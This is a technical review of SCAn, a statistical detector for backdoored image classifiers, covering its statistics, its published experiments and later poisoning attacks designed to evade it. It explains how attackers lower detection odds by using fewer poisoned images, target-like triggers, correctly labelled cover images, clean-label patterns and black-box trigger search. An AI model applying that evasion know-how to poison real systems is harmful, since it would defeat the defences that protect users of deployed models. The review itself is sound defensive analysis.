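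SCAn avoids most of this inflation by restricting its identities to the space that the clean identities span. On GTSRB, that space has at most 43 dimensions, which lowers the ceiling to about 1.0N. The restriction stops SCAn from fitting noise in hundreds of other directions, but it can also hide a gap that lies outside the space. An implementation that used plain means could catch such gaps but would lose this protection.

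### Comparing J across classes

J has no fixed threshold. SCAn instead looks for classes whose J is out of line with the rest. Tang and colleagues first rescale J to J̄ = (J − k)/√(2k), where k is a number of degrees of freedom, and then compute

J* = |J̄ − median| / (1.4826·MAD),

where the median and the MAD are those of J̄ over all classes. This is the anomaly index of Neural Cleanse with J̄ in place of the mask's norm. The threshold is much higher, at e², or about 7.39, instead of 2.

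In this invented example, a dataset has six classes of 1,000 images each. Five are clean, and their J values scatter around 637, the value the baseline predicts. In the sixth, 100 images are attack images and D is 4, so a perfect division gives a J of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 16 = 1,440. Rescaling by k does not change J* here, so the table uses J itself.

| Class | J | Distance from the median (643.5) |
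| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 610 | 33.5 |
| Clean | 625 | 18.5 |
| Clean | 637 | 6.5 |
| Clean | 650 | 6.5 |
| Clean | 665 | 21.5 |
| Target | 1,440 | 796.5 |

The median distance is 20, so one robust standard deviation is 1.4826 × 20, or 29.7. The target class has a J* of about 27, and no clean class exceeds 1.2.

The loop would find a slightly different division. It places the cut midway between the subgroup means, even though one population is nine times as large as the other, and so moves about 45 genuine images into the smaller subgroup. This raises J slightly, to about 1,530.

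Suppose the attacker uses only 20 attack images, with the same D of 4. Separating them from the genuine images would give a J of 314, about half of what a clean class gets from an arbitrary cut. The loop therefore cuts through the genuine images. Its best cut along the gap gives a J of about 750 and a J* of 3.6, which is below the threshold. The subgroup that contains the attack images also contains about 410 genuine ones.

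To be flagged in this example, the 20 attack images would have to lie about 6.5 standard deviations from the genuine ones, while 100 attack images would only have to lie about 2.1 away. These cut-offs depend on how much J varies among the clean classes. If it varied twice as much, the original attack would still have a J* of about 13, but weaker attacks would be missed.

### Problems with the statistics

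Tang and colleagues justify the rescaling with Wilks' theorem. Under this theorem, when H₀ is true, a statistic like J follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as H₁ has extra parameters. They add that a chi-square distribution with more than 50 degrees of freedom is close to normal, which would make J̄ approximately standard normal in a clean class.

The theorem in its usual form does not hold for mixtures because it requires the data to determine the parameters of H₁ even when H₀ is true. Data from a class with one population can't do that. If the two means are equal, every division of the class fits equally well, and if one subgroup is empty, its mean could be anything. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of unknowns, but SCAn's version of H₁ gives every image its own subgroup label, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of images.

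The resulting error is large. H₁ has one more mean than H₀, or 512 extra parameters for the networks used on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. A chi-square distribution with 512 degrees of freedom has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32, whatever the size of the class. By the baseline above, a clean CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images has a J of about 3,180, more than 80 standard deviations above that mean. Tang and colleagues give a much larger k, possibly "tens of thousands", without deriving it.

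The value of k has no effect on J* if it is the same for every class. Subtracting k shifts every J and the median equally, and dividing by √(2k) scales the numerator and denominator of J* by the same factor. Detection therefore depends mainly on the comparison between classes, which is a sounder basis for a detector than the theorem.

Tang and colleagues overstate the confidence that the threshold provides. They say that a J* above e² rejects H₀ with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁹. This would be true if J̄ were normal and the defender knew its median and spread exactly. On CIFAR-10, the defender has to estimate both from ten classes, one or more of which may be infected. For normal data, the MAD of ten values is roughly as informative as the standard deviation of four. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which allows for so little data, exceeds e² (about 7.39) in either direction about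 once in 200 draws.

A more practical problem is that J grows with the size of the class. If the five clean classes in the example had 500, 750, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 images, the baseline would give them J values of 318, 477, 637, 955 and 1,273. The target class would still have a J of 1,440, but its J* would fall from 27 to 1.1 because the differences in class size would hide the effect of the attack.

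Class size can also raise J*, because the attack images enlarge the target class. On GTSRB, adding 800 attack images to an average class increases it from 912 images to 1,712, which raises the baseline from 581 to 1,090 even if the attack images are indistinguishable from genuine ones. If all the clean classes were the same size and agreed as closely as in the example, this alone would give the target a J* of about 19. SCAn would flag the right class, but a defender could also find that class by counting images.

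Dividing each J by the number of images in its class would remove both effects, because large and small clean classes would then have the same baseline of 0.64. The printed formulas for J and J* don't include this step. Small classes would have noisier values, so some correction for size might still be necessary.

Because J* uses an absolute value, SCAn also flags a class whose J is unusually low, although a low J is evidence that the class is a single compact population. In the example, SCAn flags any class whose J is below about 424. J is proportional to the square of the spread, so a clean class with only 80% of the spread expected from S_ε would have a J of about 408, and SCAn would report it as contaminated. Neural Cleanse avoids the equivalent mistake by requiring the mask's norm to be below the median, and SCAn could just as easily require J to be above the median.

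The absolute value could also hide a programming error. If a program combined the reversed labels with the previous means, J would be about −1,900 for a clean class in the example and −14,560 for the target. SCAn would still flag the target, so the programmer might not notice the error.

Finally, the median describes clean classes only if most classes are clean. An attacker who infects several classes raises both the median and the MAD. If the example's five clean classes are joined by one infected class with a J of 1,440, that class has a J* of 27. With more infected classes at the same J, the J* of each falls to 21 for two, 13 for three and 9.5 for four. With five, half of all the classes are infected, and the J* of each infected class drops to 0.7. Tang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to attacks on fewer than half of the classes.

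### Screening images one at a time

Tang and colleagues also describe an online version of SCAn for a deployed model. The defender first estimates S_ε and splits each class using only the clean reference set. When an image arrives, SCAn adds it to its predicted class, updates that class's two subgroups and recalculates J*. It flags the image if J* exceeds e² and the image belongs to the subgroup with fewer clean reference images.

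Counting reference images is safer than assuming that the smaller subgroup is the malicious one. In the comparisons with other detectors, the reference set had 1,000 images, or about 23 per class on GTSRB. If an attacker sent 24 triggered images in a row, those images would outnumber the clean ones in the target class.

The online version can't catch the first attack image, because a single image is too few to form a population. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 reference images give 100 per class, and an ordinary cut through a class's clean images gives a J of about 64. Separating a single attack image from the rest gives about D², where D is its distance from them in standard deviations, so the loop would isolate the image only if it were more than roughly eight standard deviations away. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect further ones. Ma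 and colleagues call this a severe drawback for security-critical uses, since an attacker may have got past an authentication system dozens of times by then.

Fifty may also be optimistic for a system with many honest users. Tang and colleagues tested the online version on 4,000 images, half of which carried the trigger. If 50 attack images arrived among 10,000 legitimate ones in the same class, the attack fraction would be 0.005, and the loop could separate them only if D exceeded about 11.

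Ordinary traffic can also raise a false alarm. J grows with the number of images, so a class that receives more images than the others gets a higher J*, and SCAn may flag any of its images that fall in the wrong subgroup. A defender could divide J by the number of images and keep only recent ones, but an attacker who sends triggered images slowly enough would then never accumulate the 50 that SCAn needs.

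## What the original experiments on SCAn showed

The 2019 version of Tang and colleagues' paper reports tests of SCAn with four triggers on each of GTSRB, ILSVRC2012 and MegaFace, with five training runs per combination, or 60 infected networks in total. The version published in 2021 adds a much larger trial on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, with 32 infected networks for each possible target class.

### The large trial

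In the large trial, the defender had 1,000 clean images. The table gives SCAn's results against TaCT with the threshold set for a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%.

| | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected networks | 1,376 | 320 |
| Clean classes judged offline | 57,792 | 2,880 |
| Offline FPR, per class | 0.15% | 0% |
| Online FPR, per image | 0.32% | 0.47% |

At an offline FPR of 0.15%, SCAn wrongly flagged about 87 clean classes, or one for every 16 networks. At the same TPR, activation clustering flagged about 33 clean classes in each GTSRB network. Online, SCAn stopped six to nine of every 2,000 legitimate images.

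These figures measure how well J* ranks infected classes above clean ones, not how well it detects them at the published threshold of e². Fixing the TPR at 95% requires knowing which classes are infected. A defender doesn't know that and has to use e² or another preset threshold.

The experiments also lack a baseline for the perfect score on CIFAR-10. All ten classes start with 5,000 images, and the attack adds 1,000 to the target, so a defender who flagged the largest class would have found every target without a false alarm. The result is compatible with SCAn detecting a mixture, but also with J growing with class size. Counting images would work less well on GTSRB, where the clean classes differ in size, so the 0.15% there is better evidence for the method than the 0% on CIFAR-10.

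### The larger datasets

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on ILSVRC2012 and MegaFace, using 10% of the data as the clean reference set. They report that SCAn found every infected class with no false positives, and that the target class's J* was orders of magnitude higher than that of any clean class.

The experiments used only 20 networks per dataset. Even if SCAn missed 14% of infected networks in the long run, it would have about a one in 20 chance of catching all 20.

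The gap is less reassuring than its size suggests, because J grows with class size. If the attack images did make up 2% of the training set, the target class on ILSVRC2012 held about 26,900 images, while the others averaged 1,280. At the baseline of 0.64 per image, a clean class of average size would score around 800 and a class of the target's size around 17,000, even if the attack images were indistinguishable from the genuine ones. The imbalance on MegaFace would be far greater. Unless the code corrects for class size, SCAn would almost certainly have flagged the target class on both datasets, so the results are weak evidence that it can recognise two populations there.

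### How much clean data, and how clean

SCAn still separated the target class from the others when the clean images made up 0.3% of the dataset. On GTSRB that would be 118 images, fewer than three per class.

This helps a defender who has to check labels by hand, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory. The GTSRB network in the 2019 version has a representation of 256 coordinates rather than 512. Subtracting 43 class means from 118 images leaves variation in at most 75 directions, so the estimate of S_ε contains no information about the other 181. If SCAn still works, its success can't depend on an accurate within-class covariance, at least against this attack. The attack images may be so far from the genuine ones that a crude measure of distance is enough, or class size may partly explain the success.

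The published version also tests contaminated reference sets, and detection still worked with up to 17% of the set contaminated. For comparison, a defender who drew images from the poisoned training set without checking any of them would get about 2% attack images.

This tolerance may arise because SCAn averages the spread within classes over all 43 classes, which dilutes the extra spread that attack images add to the target class. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 images, including 170 attack images with the same target label and 19 genuine images of the target class. If the two groups are 4 standard deviations apart, the pooled variance along the line between them rises from 1 to about 1.28, and the measured distance falls only from 4 to 3.5. With ten classes instead of 43, the target class would hold more genuine images, and the measured distance would fall further.

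### What the online version costs

In 2019 the online version of SCAn was only a proposal with a preliminary result. The later trial measured its error rates, but it needs about 50 attack images to become reliable.

The 95% TPR doesn't show how many triggered images SCAn misses before it starts detecting them. With 2,000 triggered images in the test, SCAn could miss the first 50, and another 50 later, and still reach 95%. In that case, it would detect none of the images from an attacker who sent 40 and stopped.

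How much harm the delay does depends on whether the defender can undo earlier decisions. With a backdoor that works 98% of the time, about 49 of the first 50 attempts succeed. A photo-tagging service that stores its representations could correct those labels once SCAn flags the class, but a login system can't take back the access it granted, and the crooked administrator may need to log in as the CEO only once.

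A defender who has the training data can avoid the wait by running SCAn offline, since the training set already contains the attack images. The online version matters mostly to a defender who receives a trained network without its training data.

### Blended triggers and poison frogs

Tang and colleagues also tested SCAn on other researchers' poisoning methods. The 2017 paper *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* introduced blended triggers, which lay a pattern such as a Hello Kitty cartoon faintly over the whole image. With a random pattern, 115 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed more than 97% of the time.

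SCAn examines only representations, so a trigger's appearance should matter little, and Tang and colleagues say that SCAn detects both TaCT and known attacks. The number of attack images matters more. If an attacker added 115 attack images to a CIFAR-10 class, the attack fraction would be 0.02, and those images would have to lie about 5.4 standard deviations from the genuine ones before separating the two groups gave a higher J than splitting the class in half.

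The other method, from Shafahi and Huang's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), makes a network misclassify one particular test image. It uses no trigger, and every poisoned image has a correct label. The attacker alters each poisoned image slightly so that the network represents it much like the test image. The poisoned class can therefore contain a second population even though a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

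The test used a set of dog and fish photos, which *MetaPoison* (2020) describes as a two-class subset of ImageNet with about 2,000 images. SCAn's final step cannot identify a poisoned class when there are only two classes. The median of two J values is their midpoint, so both values are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. J* is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, for both classes, whether or not either is poisoned.

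Tang and colleagues report the raw J for this test instead. That avoids the problem, but J has no threshold, so a defender would need to compare it with something, such as the J of a similar class known to be clean.

The difficulty again depends on the number of poisoned images. Shafahi and Huang needed about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. In a class of 1,000 genuine images, those 50 would have to lie at least 3.7 standard deviations away for the loop to isolate them rather than split the class differently. When the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network, a single poisoned image is enough. That image would have to lie about 25 standard deviations away, and SCAn is not designed to detect a group containing only one image.

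### Several targets at once

Tang and colleagues tested how many infected classes SCAn can handle by planting several square triggers in different colours, each with its own target class. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected classes at eight triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), an early survey, lists this as an acknowledged weakness.

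Eight targets among GTSRB's 43 classes shouldn't be enough to distort the comparison by themselves. If the J values of the clean classes follow a normal distribution, eight outliers move the median by about 0.3 standard deviations and raise the MAD by a little over a third. The J* of an infected class would fall by roughly a quarter, which matters little if it starts far above the threshold. The small reference set is a more likely cause of the misses. It contains 1% of GTSRB, or 392 images, which is enough to make S_ε invertible with 256 coordinates but leaves the estimate noisy.

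More clean data did solve the problem. With clean data equal to 18% of the dataset, SCAn handled 21 infected classes out of 43. This test is demanding because, if all 21 infected classes have a higher J than the 22 clean ones, the median is the highest clean value and the MAD is the range of the clean values. To pass the threshold, an infected class's J must then exceed the highest clean value by about 11 times that range.

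This also takes a lot of work, since 18% of GTSRB is about 7,060 images, or 164 per class, and someone has to verify every label. The 2019 version says elsewhere that 3% is enough against attacks with multiple triggers, presumably ones with fewer triggers.

The comparison fails once more than half the classes are infected, but Tang and colleagues argue that such an attack is noticeable. On ILSVRC2012, ordinary accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

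I find this only partly convincing as a defence. A provider will notice a five-point drop in accuracy only if they know what accuracy to expect, and one who has trained only on the poisoned data has no clean network to compare against. A 58.4% success rate is also still useful to an attacker who can try twice.

Infecting more than half the classes takes over 500 targets on ILSVRC2012, which has 1,000 classes, but six on CIFAR-10, which has ten. The drop in accuracy on ILSVRC2012 is therefore weak evidence that six triggers would do similar damage to a network with ten classes.

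### Attackers who know about SCAn

The remaining tests concern an attacker who knows how SCAn works and looks for a trigger that keeps J* low. The 2019 version argues that random search would take too much computation. It puts SCAn's false negative rate below one in 10,000, so an attacker would have to train a substitute network for each of about 10,000 triggers to find one that escapes detection.

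Sixty networks are too few to establish a rate that low. The rate also looks optimistic given the later trial, where 1 in 20 infected GTSRB classes escaped detection at the threshold that gave the 0.15% FPR, without any search for a trigger that would escape. The threshold e² may be lower and catch more of them. If it isn't, an attacker might need about 20 tries to find such a trigger, provided that one that escapes in the substitute network also escapes in the provider's.

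In 2019, Tang and colleagues tested how accurately substitute networks could estimate the target class's identity vector. They trained five substitutes on the target network's own data, with the same architecture and settings. The estimates were off by an average of 55% to 66% of the distance between the identities of two different classes. When they built artificial classes with two groups that far apart, SCAn gave these classes an average J* of roughly 1,200 to 27,000, depending on the dataset, above the threshold of 7.39.

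The published version extends this to 100 retrained networks. The within-class covariance S_ε differed between networks by about as much as its own norm, so an attacker can't measure S_ε on a substitute network and expect it to match the provider's.

But a large difference between two covariance matrices can leave SCAn's results unchanged. The coordinates of a representation have no fixed order, so two training runs can learn the same features in different positions. Suppose a network has two coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and a second network is identical except that the coordinates are swapped. The norm of S_ε (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 4.1 in both networks, and the norm of the difference between the two matrices is 4.2. Yet every Mahalanobis distance is the same in both networks, and so are J and J*.

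The same objection applies to the estimated identities from 2019. Both tests rule out an attacker who copies numbers directly from one network to another. Ruling out an attacker who looks for a trigger that works across networks would require comparing J* itself over the 100 runs, or aligning the coordinates before comparing the matrices.

The trigger search comes closer to that question, because it uses J* directly. It adapts a method from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which estimates the direction of steepest change in a quantity by trying random alterations. *Output Randomization* (2021) gives the estimate as

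g = Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ / (2mσ),

where the uᵢ are m random directions, σ sets the size of the alteration and L is the quantity of interest. In the original method x is an image and each value of L takes one query to a finished classifier. In the search against SCAn, x is the trigger and L is J*, so each value requires the attacker to poison a dataset, train a network on it and run the detector.

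After 10,000 rounds, J* had not fallen. This makes a low-effort attack of this kind unlikely, but it doesn't show that no evasive trigger exists. The estimate depends on the difference in J* between two nearly identical triggers, and J* probably varies between training runs even with the same trigger. If this random variation is larger than the effect of altering the trigger, the search won't move reliably toward a lower J*. A trigger that covers a 32-by-32 colour image also has 3,072 values to adjust, and each pair of trials tests only one combination of changes to them.

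Both adaptive tests let the attacker change only the trigger, but the threat model allows much more. An attacker who controls a data source can also choose how many attack images to submit, which classes they come from, how they are labelled and what the cover images look like. The number of attack images is an obvious first thing to vary, because J depends directly on the attack fraction, and GTSRB's fraction of 0.47 in an average target class is close to the value that maximizes J. The attacker can also replace the single fixed trigger with a pattern that varies from input to input, as in the attacks Ma and colleagues describe.

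## Poisoning designed to defeat SCAn

Later attacks change much more than the trigger, and some change how the victim's network learns. An attacker can lower J = N·q(1 − q)·D² by supplying fewer attack images or by bringing them closer to the genuine images, which reduces D. The attacker can also break the formula's assumption that poisoning puts images with a second identity into the target class.

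### Triggers taken from the target class

The most direct way to reduce D is to make attack images resemble the target. Two of the three attacks in *CASSOCK* use a trigger made of features that a network already associates with the target class, such as pieces of horse pictures when the target is "horse". The network can then place an attack image near the genuine horses without learning an unrelated pattern. The third attack uses an ordinary square as the trigger but makes it fainter in attack images than in cover images.

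SCAn examined 100 poisoned datasets for each attack. The table shows how often it reported a contaminated class, the attack's success rate, and the attack's misfire rate on other classes. Each cell gives CIFAR-10 first and GTSRB second.

| Attack | Datasets SCAn flagged | Success rate | Misfire rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain source-specific | 64% / 61% | 92.8% / 93.4% | 13.7% / 15.1% |
| Varied trigger strength | 35% / 31% | 95.3% / 95.9% | 1.5% / 2.3% |
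| Target features | 3% / 0% | 93.5% / 94.6% | 2.7% / 3.5% |
| Both changes | 0% / 0% | 96.3% / 96.2% | 1.7% / 1.9% |

SCAn missed more than a third of the datasets poisoned with the plain attack, although *CASSOCK* counts it as effective against that attack. The small number of attack images probably explains much of this. The attacker poisons 5% of the source class, or 250 images on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,000 in Tang and colleagues' trial, so q is about 0.05 instead of 0.17. At that q, the attack images must lie 3.7 standard deviations from the genuine ones, rather than 2.1, for separating the two groups to give a higher J than halving the class.

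The attack fraction is the same in every row, so something else, probably a smaller D, must explain the fall from 64% to 3%. In the attack with varied trigger strength, the defender inspects training images that carry the faint trigger, while the attacker later uses the full-strength one. The representations that SCAn analyzes therefore show less of the trigger than those that activate the backdoor.

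All the datasets contained poison, so the test can't measure a false positive rate, and the three detections in the third row could be false alarms. Zero detections out of 100 is also compatible with a long-run detection rate of up to 3%.

These attacks succeed at least as often as the plain attack and misfire far less. On a face dataset with sunglasses as the trigger, the plain attack succeeded only 48.7% of the time when it never misfired on other people. Varying the trigger's strength raised this to 86.1%.

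The drawback of the two feature-based attacks is the access they require. They need a trained network from which to extract the target's features, and they add a term to the loss that the victim's network minimises. Only someone who controls the training can add this term. Yet *CASSOCK* places SCAn in a setting where the victim collects data and trains the network without interference, as in Tang and colleagues' threat model. Without the extra term, ordinary accuracy and attack success were lower on all three datasets tested.

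As printed, the term is an ordinary classification loss that gives extra weight to source, target and attack images. An attacker who only contributes data might therefore keep some of the advantage, but we can't tell how much from the 3% and 0% figures. The attack with varied trigger strength is a fairer test of SCAn because it requires no control over training, and it still cut the detection rate roughly in half.

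A defender can examine the trained network instead of the training set's representations. *Isolate Trigger* does this and worked well against one *CASSOCK* attack. Retraining the last layers on clean images helps less. After 100 passes over 2,000 clean images, the plain attack still succeeded 61% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the *CASSOCK* attacks succeeded more often.

### Attack images that don't form a group

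In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (also titled *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*), Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, including TaCT, before designing their own. Every attack left two visibly separate groups in the target class. The silhouette score, computed with the true groups, was 0.29 for TaCT, 0.47 for BadNets, which uses a small fixed patch, and 0.26 for Blend, which adds a faint overlay to the whole image.

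This contradicts Tang and colleagues' description of TaCT images as completely mingled with genuine ones. Qi and colleagues observed the separation in networks trained with standard data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips the training images.

The adaptive attacks Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch reduced the silhouette score to 0.11 and 0.09, respectively. Like TaCT, both include triggered images with correct labels, but these come from the same classes as the attack images, which makes the network less likely to learn a strong separate signal for the trigger. The trigger is also weaker in training than in use and varies from image to image, so the attack images scatter rather than share the single identity that SCAn assumes. Both attacks work on inputs from any class, so neither is source-specific.

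The table gives the share of attack images that SCAn removed and the attack's success rate without a defence, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: removed | CIFAR-10: success | GTSRB: removed | GTSRB: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Blend | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 86.4% |
| TaCT | 100% | 96.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 0% | 76.5% | 0% | 82.2% |
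| Adap-Patch | 0% | 97.5% | 35.6% | 63.1% |

Qi and colleagues set SCAn's threshold at e, or 2.72, instead of e², and where data augmentation changed a defence's result, they reported the better one. These choices somewhat favoured SCAn, so its misses are stronger evidence against it.

The zero for TaCT on GTSRB is the most surprising figure, because SCAn was built to find this attack. SCAn flagged no class. Class size may be part of the reason. The target, class 0, is one of the smallest in GTSRB, with about 210 of the 39,209 training images. Attack images made up 0.3% of the training set, or about 118, which gives a q of 0.36. That value favours SCAn, but J also grows with N, and this class holds only about 328 images, including the attack images. The attack images would have to lie 2.8 standard deviations from the clean ones for J to reach even the 581 that the baseline predicts for an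 average clean class.

The Adap-Blend result is weak evidence about adaptive design, because SCAn also found none of the images from ordinary Blend. Both attacks used only 150 attack images on CIFAR-10. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number for Blend, SCAn removed 94.7% of them. The change in q explains this quite well. The distance required for SCAn to isolate the attack images falls from 4.7 standard deviations with 150 images to 3.5 with 300, and Blend's distance is apparently between the two.

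Adap-Patch is much better evidence. Qi and colleagues also tested a version with the same triggers but without the correctly labelled images. SCAn removed 92.0% of the attack images in that version, but none when the correctly labelled images were included. The number of attack images was the same, so adding the correctly labelled images must have changed the attack images' representations.

Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the linear boundary that best separates attack images from genuine ones. The two distributions still differed, though far less than for ordinary attacks. A defender doesn't have these labels and would have to find the separating direction another way.

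Adap-Blend's success rate falls as correctly labelled triggered images are added to hide it, from 89.0% with none to 76.5% with 150 and 56.5% with 450. Adap-Patch's success rate drops little on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it was 36 percentage points below that of BadNets. Both attacks also need more altered images in total (on CIFAR-10, 300 for Adap-Blend and 450 for Adap-Patch), and they work only at moderate poisoning rates. With about 1,000 attack images, the number in Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 trial, both became considerably easier to detect.

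Because these backdoors respond to the trigger on inputs of any class, detectors that struggle with TaCT can be useful against them. STRIP stopped 99.9% of Adap-Patch inputs while rejecting 10% of clean ones, and repairing the network with the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered cut the attack's success rate to 2.2%. Neither defense had much effect on Adap-Blend. An attacker can also evade STRIP by using a weaker trigger on the deployed network. In one test, STRIP stopped only 35% of inputs, but the weaker trigger also lowered the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 59.7%.

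Neural attention distillation, which retrains a network to imitate a copy of itself fine-tuned on clean images, reduced the success rates of both attacks to below 20%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from about 92% to 81%, a loss few providers would accept for a routine precaution.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

A clean-label attack adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class and then assigns triggered images from other classes to it. The poisoned images have the same identity as the rest of their class, so the mixture that SCAn looks for may never form.

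*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested SCAn on such an attack, which uses a faint, fine-grained pattern over the whole image. The target class had a J* of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on IN-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both values are far below the threshold of 7.39, so SCAn did not flag it.

The CIFAR-10 score is the less informative of the two. The attacker poisoned 20 of the target class's 5,000 images (0.4%), and SCAn could isolate them only if they lay about 12.6 standard deviations from the others. It would probably have missed 20 mislabelled images too, so this score is weak evidence about clean labels. The defender also had only 500 clean images, too few for an invertible S_ε with 512 coordinates.

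On IN-100, the attacker poisoned 520 of the target class's 1,300 images, or 40%. At that share, SCAn could isolate the poisoned images if they were only 1.6 standard deviations from the clean ones. In the ideal case, a gap of two standard deviations would roughly double J. Either the gap was smaller than that, or the clean classes varied so much that a doubling didn't stand out. The second is hard to rule out because Yang and colleagues don't report a conventional attack's SCAn score to compare with these.

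SCAn also loses the accidental help of an enlarged target class, because a clean-label attacker alters images that are already there.

The pattern comes from applying Fisher's discriminant, the criterion SCAn uses to divide a class, to pixels instead of representations. Under a simple model of natural images, the pattern produces the largest shift, relative to ordinary variation, that the limit on pixel changes allows. The poisoned images should therefore stand out in pixel space, but they hardly do in the penultimate layer. One likely reason is that the network already has good evidence for the correct label of a poisoned image, so the trigger doesn't need to move its representation far.

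Filtering the images is therefore a natural defense. Strong Gaussian blur cut the attack's success rate from 95.7% to nearly zero on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to about 10–13% on IN-100. A filter that estimates the known pattern in each input and subtracts it left success rates of 50% and 53%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The same estimate might also reveal which training images carry the pattern, but only to a defender who already knows the pattern.

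The attacker can recover part of the loss by switching to a coarser pattern and poisoning more images, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 650 on IN-100. Under strong blur, this version succeeded 51–71% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 53–56% on IN-100. Making the trigger stronger at test time raised these rates to at least 98% on CIFAR-10 and at least 83% on IN-100, but also made the pattern more visible.

How much poisoned data the attack needs depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, one poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.4%. No test for a second population could be expected to find a single image among 5,000, because the image would have to lie about 56 standard deviations away to be detected. On IN-100, the attacker needs to supply a large share of one class, which takes a far more powerful attacker than adding 20 photos does. The success rate was 83.8% with 520 poisoned images, or 40% of the class,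 and fell to 59.2% with 460.

### Triggers that depend on a smile

TaCT makes the trigger's effect depend on the class of the input. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) makes it depend on a feature that occurs in many classes, such as a smile in face recognition or rain on a road sign. The backdoored model identifies anyone who smiles while wearing the trigger as the CEO, but correctly identifies anyone who wears it without smiling. The attack images show the trigger with the feature, and the cover images show the trigger without the feature.

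They call this a horizontal class backdoor and report that neither SCAn nor ten other defences stopped it. They say this is because existing defences rely on statistics for each class and are built on the assumption that every triggered image from an affected class will activate the backdoor. That is a good argument against searching for a trigger one pair of classes at a time, because no trigger would work on all the images of any source class. It applies less well to SCAn, which does not use source classes. SCAn tests only whether the images under a label come from two populations, and the attack images still end up under the target's label.

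A better explanation might start from the smile, which is Tang and colleagues' own example of variation. Suppose that a share p of the clean images in every class show a smile, and that smiling moves a representation by a distance s in some direction. If w is the rest of the variance in that direction, the total is w + p(1 − p)s². All the attack images smile, but only a share p of the genuine ones do, so the two means differ by (1 − p)s. The smile alone then contributes

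D² = (1 − p)²s² / (w + p(1 − p)s²),

which is always less than (1 − p)/p. If half of the clean images show a smile, D stays below 1 however strongly the network responds to smiling. If a tenth of them do, it stays below 3.

A common feature therefore belongs to the variation part, and SCAn correctly ignores most of it. Rain, which Ma, Qiu and colleagues added to the road signs with image-editing software, is a different case. If the defender's clean reference set contains no rainy signs, p is zero and the limit disappears. Rainy attack images could then stand out, but so could genuine photos taken in the rain.

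However, even a common feature does not hide the other differences between the attack images and the target's images. The attack images carry the trigger and show many different people or signs, none of which belongs to the target. SCAn would miss them only if the network discarded those differences or spread them in a way that a split into two groups captures poorly. The attack's definition does not guarantee either condition.

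The amount of poison makes the failure harder to understand. In the main GTSRB experiment, 12% of the training set was poisoned, and half of the poisoned images were attack images. These roughly 2,350 images would make up 72% of an average target class. In the face experiments, with 200 people and about 26 photos of each, the same calculation gives roughly 395 attack images and a q of 0.94. In both settings, the target class would be several times its normal size, which should raise J considerably unless the implementation corrects for class size. The reported failure is therefore a reason to doubt SCAn in practice, but weak evidence that shared features are the cause.

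This backdoor needs more poisoned data than TaCT. At a total poisoning rate of 3%, it succeeded on 85.6% of rainy signs, while TaCT reached at least 96% with a similar total. At 1%, the success rate was 72.4%, and the trigger misfired on 21.5% of signs without rain. Faces were harder than road signs, and misfire rates were between 5.6% and 9.6% even at a poisoning rate of 15%. An attacker who also controls the training can reduce the misfire rates to below 3%, but that control is again outside Tang and colleagues' threat model.

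A defence that doesn't rely on finding two populations in a class might detect these attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training image with that feature changes the network's output on other images that have it, and they flag the images that contain the strongest feature. Their definition of a feature covers any yes-or-no property of an image, including combinations such as "trigger and smile". To illustrate the measure on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned dataset, although their detector uses an approximation that takes less computation. The method would fail if some natural feature were stronger than the backdoor, and an attacker can make that more likely by diluting the trigger's effect with correctly labelled images that contain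 it.

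## Beatrix and the case against comparing means

SCAn detects a second population by its mean. But two groups of representations can share a mean and still differ in how much they vary, or in which features occur together. Ma and colleagues designed the detector Beatrix to pick up such differences. They focus mainly on the dynamic backdoor, which they argue SCAn can't detect.

### A different trigger for every image

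In a dynamic backdoor, a second neural network, the generator, produces a separate trigger g(x) for each image x. If an attacker copies one image's trigger onto any other image, the model should still classify that other image correctly. TaCT instead uses a single trigger that works only on images from certain classes.

Most of Ma and colleagues' tests use an existing attack of this kind, the input-aware dynamic backdoor. During training, about a tenth of the images carry a trigger made for them and the target label, while another tenth carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label. These mismatched images serve much the same purpose as TaCT's cover images. On four datasets, matching triggers produced the target label at least 98.5% of the time, and the models correctly classified 81% to 96% of the images with mismatched triggers.

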